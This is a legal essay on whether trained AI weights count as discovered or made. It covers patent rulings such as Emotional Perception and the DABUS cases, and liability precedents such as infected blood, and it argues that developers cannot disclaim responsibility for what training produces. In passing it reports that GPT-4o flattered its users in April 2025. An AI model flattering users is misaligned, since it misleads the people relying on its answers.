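Few writers seem to have asked whether a model's weights are a product of nature. American disputes over AI patents have mostly concerned a separate rule against patenting abstract ideas. Zuchniarz (2024), in *Rogue AI Patents and the USPTO's Rejection of Alice*, traces these disputes to *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that broadened the rule and made much software unpatentable. The Patent Office's approval rate for AI applications fell by more than 10% within a year, then rose sharply in 2019 after the Office relaxed its guidance to examiners. Zuchniarz thinks courts may strike down many of the resulting patents, but would like courts to accept patents on most AI models.

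The four cases still give a fair idea of how an argument over weights would go. The argument that weights are found starts with what training does. In Zuchniarz's example of a program that learns to recognize dogs, a learning algorithm goes through labeled pictures and picks out the features that the dog pictures share. Those features were already in the pictures, just as BRCA1 was on chromosome 17 before Myriad looked for it. A language model similarly picks up patterns that were already in the text.

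Some writing on copyright takes this idea further. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers whether weights are a compressed version of the training data, in which case any copyright in the data would extend to the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on whether someone can reliably reproduce the work from the weights. If a model can recite a whole novel on request, its developer has stored the novel in an unusual format, even though the weights look nothing like a book. The isolated gene in *Myriad* was also a new molecule, but the Court focused on the information it carried rather than its chemistry.

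The argument works well for memorized passages and individual patterns. Suppose a developer examines a medical model and learns that a certain combination of blood results often comes before kidney failure. The developer has discovered a fact about patients and cannot patent it, however much the training cost.

The comparison works less well for a model as a whole. Its more basic weakness is that bacteria and genes existed without human help, whereas people wrote the text on the internet. If a model recites a novel, the novelist wrote those sentences. So even if a developer did not create something, someone else may have.

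The opposing argument is, correctly, that no such set of numbers exists in nature, and cDNA is the closest parallel. The data and the algorithm may dictate the weights, much as a single training example fixed w at 3 in y = wx. But the Court was willing to assume that nature dictated the sequence of cDNA, and it still allowed the patent because the technician had produced something new. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* similarly raises the possibility that weights represent a new work that is based on the training data but substantially different from it, and that exists only because of the weights.

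New numbers alone are weak evidence, though. Anyone can change the last decimal place of one weight and get a new list of numbers without changing how the model behaves. The extra pair of nucleotides in Myriad illustrates the same problem. The model's abilities are better evidence. Unlike the text it was trained on, a model can answer questions, including ones that nobody in the text ever asked. A fine-tuned model also has a manner that its developer gave it. In this respect a finished model resembles Chakrabarty's bacterium, which could do something that its ingredients could not do separately.

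The product-of-nature doctrine probably would not stop a developer from patenting a model, but it would stop the developer from claiming the individual patterns the model had learned. The patent could still fail under the rule against patenting abstract ideas. In Britain, *Emotional Perception v. Comptroller* also raised the question of whether trained weights are a computer program.

Copyright law may well treat the same weights differently. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in their models, partly because weights can be seen as purely functional. They add that this casts doubt on the companies' licenses that forbid harmful or competing uses. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes a developer the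 author of the weights. A company could thus, on the same facts, count as the inventor of a model but not as its author.

### Monopoly and risk

The product-of-nature doctrine exists because a patent is a monopoly. The Court worried that patents on natural things would "tie up" the basic tools of research, and Myriad's conduct showed how that could happen. Myriad wrote to a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that offered BRCA testing, and the laboratory agreed to stop. Myriad sued other providers and became the only one left. One of its patent claims covered any stretch of just 15 nucleotides from the BRCA1 sequence.

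Refusing a patent denies the applicant a monopoly but has little other legal effect. As the Federal Circuit explained in *Roslin*, anyone may make and sell an article that cannot be patented, provided they do not infringe a patent on the method of making it. That permission does not protect a seller whose goods hurt someone. Suppose a seed company sold Bond's mixture after the Supreme Court struck down his claim, and carelessly let a plant disease get into the packages. Farmers who lost their crops could sue for negligence. It would be no defense that nature made the disease, or that nobody could patent the bacteria. Courts have also had to decide who pays for harm from blood, a product that nobody designed.

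*Chakrabarty* is unusually explicit in separating patents from risk. Opponents of the patent warned that genetic research might spread disease and pollution, and some scientists thought it might threaten the human race. The Court declined to weigh these dangers. It said that refusing patents would not stop the research, and that judges were not competent to decide such matters, which belonged to Congress and the executive. Its finding that the bacterium was Chakrabarty's own handiwork therefore did not decide who would pay if the bacterium escaped and did damage, and neither would a finding that it was nature's.

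Some facts that don't matter for a patent are central to liability. Discovering a natural gene does not make anyone its owner, and Myriad's years of searching earned it no right to the genes. In a negligence case, how hard a developer searched for dangerous behavior bears directly on whether it took reasonable care. What it found also matters, because a plaintiff's case is much easier if the developer released a model with a by-product it knew about.

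Patent and liability disputes also differ in who defines them. A patent applicant writes the claims, and Roslin lost partly because its claims did not include the differences it wanted to rely on. In a liability case, the injured user chooses what to complain about, which can include behavior the developer never mentioned.

Burk draws a parallel between biotechnology and trained AI, but only for patents. Burk is confident that patent law can handle machine learning with minor adjustments, yet also says that AI poses "profound and fundamental challenges" for law and social policy more generally. Burk's confidence about patents can't simply be extended to accidents, because the markedly-different test is a rule about who may exclude competitors. A court that borrowed it for a tort case would be using it to decide who should compensate victims.

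Frankfurter's complaint about "the work of nature" in patent law applies at least as strongly to accidents. A boiler explodes according to the laws of physics, but its maker may still be liable for leaving out a safety valve. If natural causes were an excuse, hardly any manufacturer would pay damages.

The other is the distinction between a thing and the method that produced it. Campbell and Wilmut could not patent Dolly, but nobody doubted that the cloning method was theirs. A court could likewise accept that training had "found" a harmful behavior and still judge the training, and the developer's own patent applications might help it do so. An applicant must describe an invention in writing and point out what is distinctive about it. If a company has told the Patent Office that its training method makes a model safer or more obliging, a plaintiff can use that statement as evidence of what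 the company could control.

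## Emotional Perception v. Comptroller: whether trained weights are a program

Emotional Perception AI, a startup, applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends music. The Patents Act 1977 doesn't allow patents on "a program for a computer … as such", but the company argued that its trained network wasn't a program, because the weights had come from training and no programmer had given the network instructions. The found-behavior argument starts from the same facts, but its purpose is to avoid paying damages, while Emotional Perception wanted a patent. The dispute went from the UK Intellectual Property Office through three courts, and the judges disagreed about which part of the system was the program.

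### A network that matches music by mood

Music websites usually recommend songs of the same genre, or songs that other listeners have put on the same playlists. Emotional Perception wanted to recommend music that feels similar, whatever its genre. In the High Court judgment, *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, Mann (2023) explains how the company's system does this with two neural networks, which are models made of layers of connected units that each apply weights to the numbers they receive.

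The first network processes written descriptions of tracks, such as "sad" or "relaxing", and gives each track coordinates on a kind of map. Tracks with similar descriptions land close together. The second network analyzes only physical properties of the recordings, such as timbre, speed and loudness, and places the tracks on its own map. Training adjusts the second network's weights until the distances on its map match those on the first map.

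A toy version with one weight shows what this involves. Suppose the second network measures only loudness, and places each track at w times its loudness. Two tracks have loudness 10 and 4, and their descriptions put them 3 apart on the first map, so w ought to be 0.5. Another two have loudness 8 and 6 and ought to be 2 apart, which requires w to be 1. No value satisfies both pairs, so training looks for the one that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

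(6w − 3)² + (2w − 2)²

The answer is w = 0.55, a compromise that fits neither pair exactly. A real network has far more weights, and training may produce any of many sets that work about equally well.

When the results are good enough, the company freezes the weights. A listener can then submit a track that nobody has described, and the system places it on the second map and sends back a track near it. For a sad folk song, it might send back a sad piano piece.

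Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the patent office, refused the application in June 2022. He accepted that the network had adjusted itself, but said that a programmer had defined the problem and the training approach, and that the network had built a model within those limits. He considered this "still no more than a computer program".

### The High Court separates the trainer from the trained

After the appeal hearing, Mann decided that neither side had clearly identified the computer or the program, and asked both for further written arguments. A neural network can be a physical box whose units are electronic parts, or software that imitates such a box on an ordinary computer. In its reply, the patent office conceded that the physical kind contains no program of the sort the statute excludes, and this concession shaped the result.

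Mann reasoned that the imitation has the same layers and weights as the box and gives the same outputs. If the box runs no program, he concluded, neither does the imitation, even though ordinary software runs underneath it. The company agreed that training used a program, but Mann held that the patent did not claim that program, only the idea of training on pairs of files toward a particular objective. He allowed the appeal in November 2023, and added that even if he was wrong about the program, sending a listener a well-chosen file was a technical effect that took the invention outside the exclusion.

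Mann's reasoning about the network depends on the office's concession. The office gave no reason for it, so he suggested as a reason that a physical network does not carry out instructions a human laid down in advance. He declined to decide whether the office had been right to concede the point. While discussing what counts as a computer, he also remarked that one might call the frozen weights instructions. If they are instructions, the network seems to be a program, unless a program needs a human author.

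### Instructions that no person wrote

The Court of Appeal's *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks -v- Emotional Perception AI* (2024) rejected that condition and restored the refusal. Tufty the Cat's *Emotional Perception at Court of Appeal* (2024), a post on a patent law blog, reports that Lord Justice Birss took a program to be a set of instructions for a computer to do something. As NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) recounts, the court found those instructions in the network's weights and biases. (A bias is another number that training sets, which a unit adds to its weighted inputs.)

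The company had argued that a program requires a human programmer. Birss thought this neither relevant nor helpful, because computers do not run the code that people write. Software first translates it from a language programmers can read into machine code, which humans generally can't read. If instructions had to come directly from a person, most of what runs on an ordinary laptop would not count as a program.

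In *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents*, decided on February 11, 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the network is a program. The company argued that a computer must have a central processor that carries out logical commands one after another, and that a neural network has no such commands. The justices replied that this definition would tie the law to the technology common today and exclude quantum computers and old analog ones. But they thought the Court of Appeal went too far in calling any machine that processes information a computer. According to NIPC Law, they pointed out that this would include a basic oven and a smoke detector.

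The court reasoned that a network is a set of instructions for manipulating data, not a piece of hardware, because it can run on several kinds of hardware. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a law report, summarizes the ruling as covering even a network whose weights a manufacturer has fixed permanently in a circuit. That removes the High Court's starting point, which was that a physical network contains no program.

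Strictly, the program is the whole network, not just the weights. GJE's *An end to an emotional journey*, a commentary from a firm of patent attorneys, lists the network's parts as the arrangement of the units, the functions they apply and the learned weights. The weights would be of little use on their own, much as the numbers 3 and 1 don't describe a line until someone puts them into y = 3x + 1. People chose the arrangement and the functions, and training supplied the weights. The court therefore treated the work of engineers and the result of an automated search as one program.

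The passage that matters most for the found-behavior argument is about where instructions come from. In IPPT's summary, there is "no justification for drawing a distinction in law" between instructions that a computer creates and those that a human creates. Once a court accepts this, it also makes no difference whether the computer generated the instructions by translating a programmer's code or through training.

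But translation and training differ in how well people can predict the result, which matters outside patent law. Software that translates code is supposed to preserve what the programmer wrote. If a programmer writes that a discount applies to orders over £50, the machine code should apply it to those orders and no others. Training begins with examples and an objective, and Emotional Perception's engineers could not have listed in advance which songs their network would pair. The comparison is a good reason to call both results programs, but a developer could accept the whole ruling and still deny that it foresaw what its model did.

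The court's definition also refers to instructions that produce "desired" manipulations of data. It would be a strained reading of that word for a developer to say that unwanted behavior is not part of the program. A payroll program that miscalculates overtime is still a program, though nobody wanted the error. In a trained model, the same weights also produce both wanted and unwanted behavior. The weights that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 also produced its useful answers.

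### Why the company won, and then lost again

The UK Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal even though the network was a program. For almost 20 years, British courts had asked whether an invention made a new technical contribution apart from any excluded matter, such as a program. The justices replaced this test with the European Patent Office's approach, under which the exclusion does not apply if the claimed invention uses any physical hardware, however ordinary. The court called this a "very low hurdle". Emotional Perception's claims met this requirement because they included a database, a communications network and a user's device. The court sent the case back to the patent office to consider the remaining requirements, including whether the invention was new and not obvious.

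The company still did not get its patent. GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues* reports that an examination in May 2026 found no inventive step, meaning that any advance was obvious. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* describes the hearing that followed, which the firm's lawyers watched. The company argued that its contribution lay in the training objective, which was to make the distances on one map converge with those on the other. The patent office asked whether that objective would still be technical if a bank used it to assess loan applications. In October, World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* reported that the office had turned the company down and that the company's counsel had complained of "archaic thinking".

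Throughout the case, Emotional Perception said both that no human had programmed the trained network and that the network was its invention. These positions are consistent because the company claimed credit for the method and the training objective and denied only having written the weights. Its main patent claim defined the network by how it was trained. An AI developer defending a lawsuit would find it awkward to say that no human programmed its network without also accepting that the network was its invention. If choosing the training objective is enough to make the network the developer's invention, the developer can hardly say that its choices have nothing to do with the network's behavior, though it could still argue that the objective was reasonable.

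### Two American decisions on training

When American courts apply the rule against patenting abstract ideas, they ask what the applicant added. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit invalidated several patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programs television stations show in which areas. Recentive stressed that it trained its models repeatedly and that they adjusted to new data. The court answered that repeated training is inherent in machine learning, so doing it with television schedules was not an invention. The court did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

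*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) concerned an improvement of that kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind had applied for a patent on a way to teach a model a second task without ruining its performance on the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method estimates how important each weight is to the first task, then discourages training from moving the important ones. In simplified form, training on the second task tries to minimize

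error on the new task + Σ importance × (change in weight)²

where the sum runs over all the weights. Moving a weight of importance 10 adds ten times as much to the total as moving a weight of importance 1 by the same amount, so training mostly changes the weights that the first task can spare. An appeals panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which included the Office's director, John Squires, accepted this as an improvement in how the model works and withdrew the finding that it was an abstract idea. It left in place a separate finding that the claims were obvious.

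The DeepMind researchers wrote a rule for estimating a weight's importance, and a computer applied it to each weight to determine which ones to protect. Although the researchers did not pick the weights themselves, the panel treated the model's better memory as a benefit of their method. They did not need to know what any one weight does, and neither did OpenAI when it restored the earlier GPT-4o.

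Under *Recentive*, a developer who used only standard training has invented nothing, but being unable to patent a thing is no defense when it hurts someone. And if repeated adjustment of the weights is a normal part of machine learning, as the Federal Circuit held, then developers know before they start that training will change the model in ways they have not written down, though they may not know which ways.

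### From classification to blame

None of these decisions names an author of the weights. The British courts did not need one, because they held that instructions can form a program whether or not a person wrote them. The American decisions treat training as a technique that people use and sometimes improve. None of this supports the view that trained models are found, like the natural genes and bacteria that American courts have held cannot be patented.

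This makes the found-behavior argument somewhat less appealing but doesn't necessarily defeat it. The argument is that a court has no plan to judge, because an automated process set the weights. An automated process did set them, and all the judges in *Emotional Perception* could accept that. But to show that there is no plan to judge, a defendant would need some reason other than the absence of a human author, such as evidence that no reasonable choice of data or objective would have prevented the harm.

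These rulings also do not bind courts in liability cases, because they interpret patent statutes. In *Emotional Perception*, finding that the network was a program did not decide whether the exclusion applied. In tort law, calling a network a program could help either side, because courts in chatbot lawsuits are still deciding whether software is a product.

Suppose a parent asks a system like Emotional Perception's for something similar to a lullaby, and it sends a gentle song with obscene lyrics because its engineers chose to measure only how music sounds. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the company could not deny that its network was a program, though it could truthfully say that nobody had picked the song. If the parent sued for negligence and had an injury the law recognizes, the court would ask whether the engineers should have expected this kind of mistake and how much it would have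 cost to check the lyrics.

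## The DABUS applications: who gets credit for what a machine finds

Emotional Perception claimed a trained network as its own invention, whereas Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, sought patents on things he said his neural network, DABUS, had invented without him. He applied in Britain in late 2018, later named DABUS as the inventor, and asked to own the patents himself. His applications, which reached 18 jurisdictions, are the fullest test so far of who gets the credit when a machine finds something useful. They also bear on a common intuition that a company claiming credit for what its AI finds should accept the blame too.

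One invention was a food or drink container whose fractal wall has pits and bulges that let several containers lock together and make each one easier to grip. The other was an emergency beacon that flashes in an unusual rhythm, at about four pulses a second, to stand out from other lights. Thaler brought the applications as test cases with a team that included Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. The team argues on its website (Artificial Inventor Project, 2026) that it would be unfair to human inventors if people took credit for inventive work they had not done.

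### No inventor, and no fruit

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against the American applications based on the text of the Patent Act. The act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, which ordinarily means a human being. It also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, using the pronouns "himself or herself" but not "itself". Thaler had submitted this statement on DABUS's behalf. The court saw no need to consider the nature of invention or whether AI systems have rights.

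The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention, and anyone else who wants the patent must claim it through the inventor, as an employer or a buyer does. DABUS is not a person, so there was no inventor for Thaler to claim through.

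Thaler replied that owning the machine was enough. He relied on accession, an old property rule under which the owner of a cow owns its calf and the owner of a tree owns its fruit. He said the inventions were the fruits of DABUS. The justices answered that accession covers new physical things that come from existing ones, while Thaler was claiming ideas for devices and methods.

Lord Justice Arnold had explained the difference more fully in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021). Whoever has the cow in a locked barn usually has the calf too, and can keep everyone else away from both. But any number of people can use an idea at once, even if the machine that produced it is locked up. Arnold also mentioned a photograph taken with a borrowed camera. The copyright may belong to the person who took the photograph, but the camera's owner doesn't get it just by owning the camera.

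Lord Justice Birss, who later wrote about programs in *Emotional Perception*, dissented. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads about the container and patents it under the burglar's own name. Thaler could probably sue for breach of confidence, and Birss thought it would be odd if a court could uphold that claim but not say that Thaler had the better right to the patent. But protecting a secret does not require anyone to own the information. Arnold cited an Australian case in which a man stole four twigs from a nectarine breeder's orchard and grew trees from them. The breeder recovered the wood because the thief had taken a trade secret, and the court did not have to treat the tree's genetic information as property.

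None of these courts investigated whether DABUS had worked alone. The British and American patent offices did not dispute Thaler's account, so the judges assumed it was true. The UK Supreme Court added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. The rulings are therefore poor evidence that a machine can produce something without human involvement. If an AI company told a court after an accident that its system had acted alone, the opposing party would have strong reason to dispute the claim.

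### Courts that looked at what Thaler did

In June 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court considered Thaler's own role. It refused to register DABUS as an inventor but accepted his fallback request to be named as the inventor himself. The court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), says that an inventor must contribute to the AI process and "recognise the existence of the invention". According to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor*, Thaler qualified partly because he had trained DABUS and supplied its data. A note from the Swiss university USI, *Who can be an inventor?*, adds that the application must still be examined further.

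German law requires less human involvement. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that an application must name a human inventor, but that the human's influence on the invention need not be inventive or even substantial, according to Mondaq's *AI cannot be named as inventor*. On that view, almost any AI output has a human inventor, because somebody set up the system and ran it.

Most other decisions have gone against Thaler. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new. An Australian judge ruled for Thaler the same year, but a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision. Thaler later filed British applications naming himself as the inventor, arguing that he had caused the inventions to be made, but lost again. The European Patent Office's appeal board rejected a similar attempt in February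 2026.

In Japan, the IP High Court (2025) left the protection of AI inventions to the legislature. SOFTIC, a Japanese software foundation, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on March 4, 2026. Appeals were still pending that month in Canada, Brazil, China, New Zealand and South Korea. South Korea has since issued guidance on how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted invention (Son, 2026, *Korean IP policy for AI-assisted output clarifies the standard of human contribution*).

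### A complete idea in someone's mind

Very few applicants will follow Thaler in saying they did not invent what they want to patent. Most will say that a person invented something with help from AI, a situation the Federal Circuit expressly left open. American law then asks who conceived the invention. Conception means forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research. An engineer who wants a cup that stacks better has conceived one when she can say what shape its wall has and how one wall grips the next; until then she has only a goal.

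The US Patent Office has given two accounts of how this applies to AI. Its February 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. At least one person had to contribute significantly to the invention, whether or not the AI system had also done enough to count as a co-inventor had it been human. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) explains that a person might qualify by building or training a system to get a particular solution to a specific problem, but not just by giving the system a general goal.

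The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) withdrew all of this. It describes AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. A machine can't be a joint inventor, so when one person works with an AI system, there are no joint inventors' contributions to compare, and the only issue is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

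The new guidance is simpler, but it helps least when the AI did most of the work. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a better cup, and it returns a finished design for a fractal wall. Once she understands the design, she has a complete idea in her mind, but if a colleague had handed her the same design, the colleague would be the inventor. The Congressional Research Service also finds the guidance arguably less clear when an AI system supplies some or all of the core idea. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the old and new guidance rest on the same court decisions, and attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be friendlier to applicants.

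### Search and accident

Under section 103 of the Patent Act, an invention must not be obvious to people in the field, but the way someone made it does not rule out a patent. The Federal Circuit has noted that Congress meant the second rule to make clear that an inventor needs no "flash of creative genius". If a laboratory tests 5,000 glues in alphabetical order and finds one that holds under water, that glue may be patentable even though the search took no brilliance.

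Thaler argued that section 103 forbids refusing a patent on the ground that a machine made the invention. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the section concerns how inventions are made and a separate definition determines who can be an inventor. A person can therefore use an automated search, but someone still has to conceive the invention it finds.

When an invention comes from a search or an accident, conception often comes late. Inventors usually have the idea first and build the thing afterwards, but courts recognize that the two can happen together. This is common in chemistry and biology, where results are too unpredictable to describe beforehand. Researchers who make hybridomas, for example, cannot have a definite idea of an antibody until they obtain it.

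Suppose a chemist trying to make a lubricant leaves a flask out overnight and finds a clear, tough film on the glass. If she realizes that the film is a new material and works out what it is, she has conceived it. If she scrubs the flask without examining the film, she has made it but not invented it, and a colleague who later repeats the accident and understands the result can be the inventor.

American plant patents go only to people who both helped create the plant and recognized that it was unique. A hiker who spots a mutant rose growing wild cannot patent it, but a breeder who finds one in her own nursery beds may be able to. The Swiss court's rule for AI has the same two parts, since Thaler had both worked on DABUS and recognized what it produced.

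### Should blame follow credit?

Suppose a drug company trains a model to propose new molecules. The model finds an antibiotic, and the company patents it through the chemist who recognized its value. The company also sells a sedative that the model found, and it turns out to damage people's livers. The company then says nobody designed the sedative because training and search found it. According to the symmetry argument, a company that claims credit for what its system finds must also accept blame for it.

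This argument has a good deal in its favor. The work that earned Thaler credit in Switzerland, such as training the system and supplying its data, is the same kind of work that developers do on a model that later causes harm. The Patent Office's view of AI as a tool also fits the argument, since people are used to answering for how they use tools. And Thaler told the UK Supreme Court that he had designed DABUS to make inventions, so its output was "by no means unexpected". Like Emotional Perception's claim to have invented its network, that statement would be awkward for a defendant in a liability case.

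There is also an economic reason to make the company that keeps a model's income pay for the damage the model's products do. Suppose running the drug model costs $2 million a year and brings in $10 million, but its products do $12 million of damage to patients. If the company keeps the income and pays for none of the damage, it makes $8 million a year and will go on running the model, even though the company and patients together lose $4 million. If the company has to pay for the damage, it bears that loss itself and will stop or find a safer method.

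Yet this calculation doesn't depend on patents. If the company earned the same $10 million by selling unpatented drugs, making it pay would have the same effect. The case for making the company pay is based on the harm and the company's ability to reduce it, and a patent is only one of many ways to profit from a risky activity.

The main objection is that credit and liability serve different purposes. A patent is meant to encourage people to invent things and tell the public how they work, while liability compensates the injured and gives people a reason to take care. The maker of a chair may have to pay if it collapses, even if the chair is too ordinary to patent. Someone who invents a new chair and licenses the design to a factory does not normally have to pay if a chair collapses because the factory used rotten wood.

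The Patent Act separates credit for inventing from blame for infringing. The Federal Circuit pointed out that a corporation can infringe a patent but cannot be an inventor, so a rule that only inventors can be blamed would exempt every company. Companies own patents because human inventors, usually their employees, transfer their rights to them.

Thaler's comparison with fruit doesn't support symmetry either. The owner of an apple tree owns the apples without doing anything to earn them. If a branch falls on a neighbor's car, the owner usually pays only if they were careless, such as by ignoring obvious rot. The traditional common-law rule for straying cattle made the owner pay for trampled crops without proof of carelessness. Both owners keep what their property produces, but the law gives them different responsibilities for the damage it does.

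The objection would also apply to an AI developer who cited the DABUS rulings to argue that no human is responsible for what no human invented. As with Bond's bacteria, being unable to patent a product is no defense for whoever sells it. The UK Supreme Court said it was only interpreting the 1977 act, not deciding whether the law should allow patents on what machines invent.

There may even be good reasons to give less credit as AI improves while keeping the same blame. If machines make inventing less expensive, society has less need to reward inventors with a monopoly. But that is no reason to protect people less from the results, since cheaper invention also means more products whose dangers nobody has examined.

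### What recognition changes

Part of the symmetry argument still holds, because a company can rely on different legal rules in different courts but should give the same facts in each. If the drug company's chemist swears that she conceived the sedative, the company can't plausibly say later that nobody there understood what the molecule was. But her oath doesn't prove she knew that it harms the liver. She can have a complete idea of a molecule, including its structure and how to make it, without knowing that it is toxic.

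Recognition also matters in both branches of law. The chemist with the flask had no claim to the film until she understood what she had made. If she then notices that the film gives off a poisonous gas, she can no longer say that the danger was undiscovered, and she would be careless to send samples to customers without a warning. A developer's position changes in the same way when testing turns an undiscovered behavior into a known by-product.

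In both settings, recognition usually matters most when the person also helped make the thing. An outsider who notices that another company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice generally has no legal duty to fix it, just as the hiker has no right to patent the rose. The chatbot's developer is in a different position because it trained the model and still offers it to the public.

But failing to recognize something has very different consequences in patent law and negligence law. The chemist who scrubs out her flask loses a possible patent but owes nobody anything, while a developer who overlooks a danger that reasonable care would have revealed may have to pay for the harm. Negligence can also rest on much vaguer knowledge than conception requires. The unease that OpenAI's testers felt about the GPT-4o update could not support a patent, but reasonable care may require a company to investigate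 such a feeling.

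## Infected blood: liability for products nobody designed

Nobody designs blood, chickens or dogs, yet people have long sued those who supply or keep them. Some of these lawsuits have failed, but rarely because the court had no design to judge.

The closest legal parallel to a trained model is donated blood. In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the English High Court decided whether 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions could recover damages from the blood services of England and Wales. The claimants included a boy infected at seven after a road accident, who later cleared the virus, and a patient infected at 45 during routine surgery, who eventually needed a liver transplant.

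### What the blood services knew

Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could spread hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. The UK began screening all donated blood for hepatitis B in December 1972, but some patients still fell ill. By 1975 researchers had recognized that something else was responsible, and they called the illness non-A, non-B hepatitis. British specialists thought that between 1 and 3% of donations carried it, but they couldn't tell which ones because nobody had found the virus.

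Even a 1% infection rate could be serious for a patient who needed a lot of blood. Someone who received ten bags from ten donors had a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting at least one infected bag.

The American company Chiron identified the virus in spring 1988, and a test followed in 1989. The first version detected about 90% of donations infected with one common type of the virus but only about 30% of those infected with other types. Japan, Australia and France were screening blood with it by about March 1990. England and Wales began screening in September 1991, after a better version became available, and infections from transfusions almost stopped.

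Two cruder tests had existed for years. One measured a liver enzyme that rises with hepatitis but also with heavy drinking or obesity. The other checked for signs of a past hepatitis B infection, which suggested that a donor might have injected drugs. American blood banks began using both in 1986, but British ones used neither.

### Why unavoidability was no defense

The claimants relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put a 1985 European directive on defective products into British law. They did not allege negligence. Under the act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect in all the circumstances. The blood services argued that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible, so patients were entitled to expect only that the services had taken the precautions available at the time.

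Burton disagreed. The directive was meant to spare injured people from having to prove fault, and he thought that asking what precautions a producer could have taken would in effect reintroduce fault. He had just heard roughly twenty days of evidence on precautions, which had sounded to him very like a negligence trial. He therefore refused to consider whether the services could have avoided the infections or how much that would have cost.

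Burton divided products into standard ones, which perform as the producer intends, and non-standard ones, which differ from the rest in a way that makes them less safe. The services argued that all their blood was alike, since every bag carried the same risk. He called this "a very philosophical approach". But 99 bags in 100 were harmless, and the infected one was not what the services meant to supply. Patients had not accepted the risk, because doctors knew about it but rarely told them.

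The lack of a design did not help the services. Burton cited the Spanish scholar Solé Feliu, who classed infected blood as a manufacturing defect partly because there is "no design whatsoever". Burton did not adopt this classification because the directive does not use the American categories. But Solé Feliu's reasoning is almost the reverse of the found-behavior argument, since it treats the lack of a design as a reason to apply the stricter rule for manufacturing defects.

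The services also relied on the directive's development-risk defense, which protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. They argued that nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag until the new test arrived. Burton held that the defense covers only unknown risks. Once a producer knows that some of its products will have a certain defect, it sells them at its own risk, even if it can't tell which ones they are. A non-standard product "may qualify once" for the defense, before anybody has discovered the problem. After that, the defense fails even if the producer didn't know about the problem, as long as the information was reasonably accessible somewhere in the world.

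Germany's Federal Supreme Court had taken a similar view of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, although the factory had carried out seven inspections. But a Dutch court had allowed the defense for blood infected with HIV that no practical test could have detected, and an Australian court had allowed it, under a differently worded statute, for oysters carrying hepatitis A.

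The claimants would have won even without Burton's rejection of unavoidability. In case he was wrong about the law, he also considered what the services should have done and concluded that they should have had the cruder tests in place by March 1988 and the new one by March 1990. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) put the claimants' total compensation at more than £6 million. No higher court reviewed the ruling because the government did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament.

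A developer who says nobody could have predicted a particular harmful answer is in much the same position as the blood services, which could not identify the infected bags. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about medicine. The developer can't say which conversations will go wrong, but it knows some will. On Burton's reasoning, the bad advice is a known by-product, so the developer can no longer use the development-risk defense.

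It is less clear what would count as the product. A model has no clean copy to compare with a faulty one, so Burton would probably have called it a standard product. He accepted that defects in standard products are harder to judge. An injured user might argue that each answer is like a separate bag of blood, and that most answers are fine. For that argument to succeed, a court would have to accept that a single answer is a product.

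In another respect, developers have less excuse than the blood services. A blood service can question donors, test their blood and throw away what fails, but it cannot change how the body makes blood. The services also had a duty to keep supplying hospitals. A developer can retrain the model with different data or a different reward, restore an earlier version, or withdraw the model.

### Two cases about artificial hips

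Later English judges have let producers argue more in their defence. In the High Court case *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (2016), the steel stem of Anthony Wilkes's artificial hip had snapped while he was walking, three years after his operation. The manufacturer, DePuy, had sold nearly 133,000 stems in that range and received 26 complaints of fractures.

Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that safety is always relative, because no effective medical product is free of risk and reducing one danger may increase another. He thought a court could, in suitable cases, consider a product's benefits and cost, and how easily the producer could have avoided a risk. He cited an earlier case about scalding drinks at McDonald's, where the restaurant could have prevented every scald by serving its coffee cold, but people want hot coffee.

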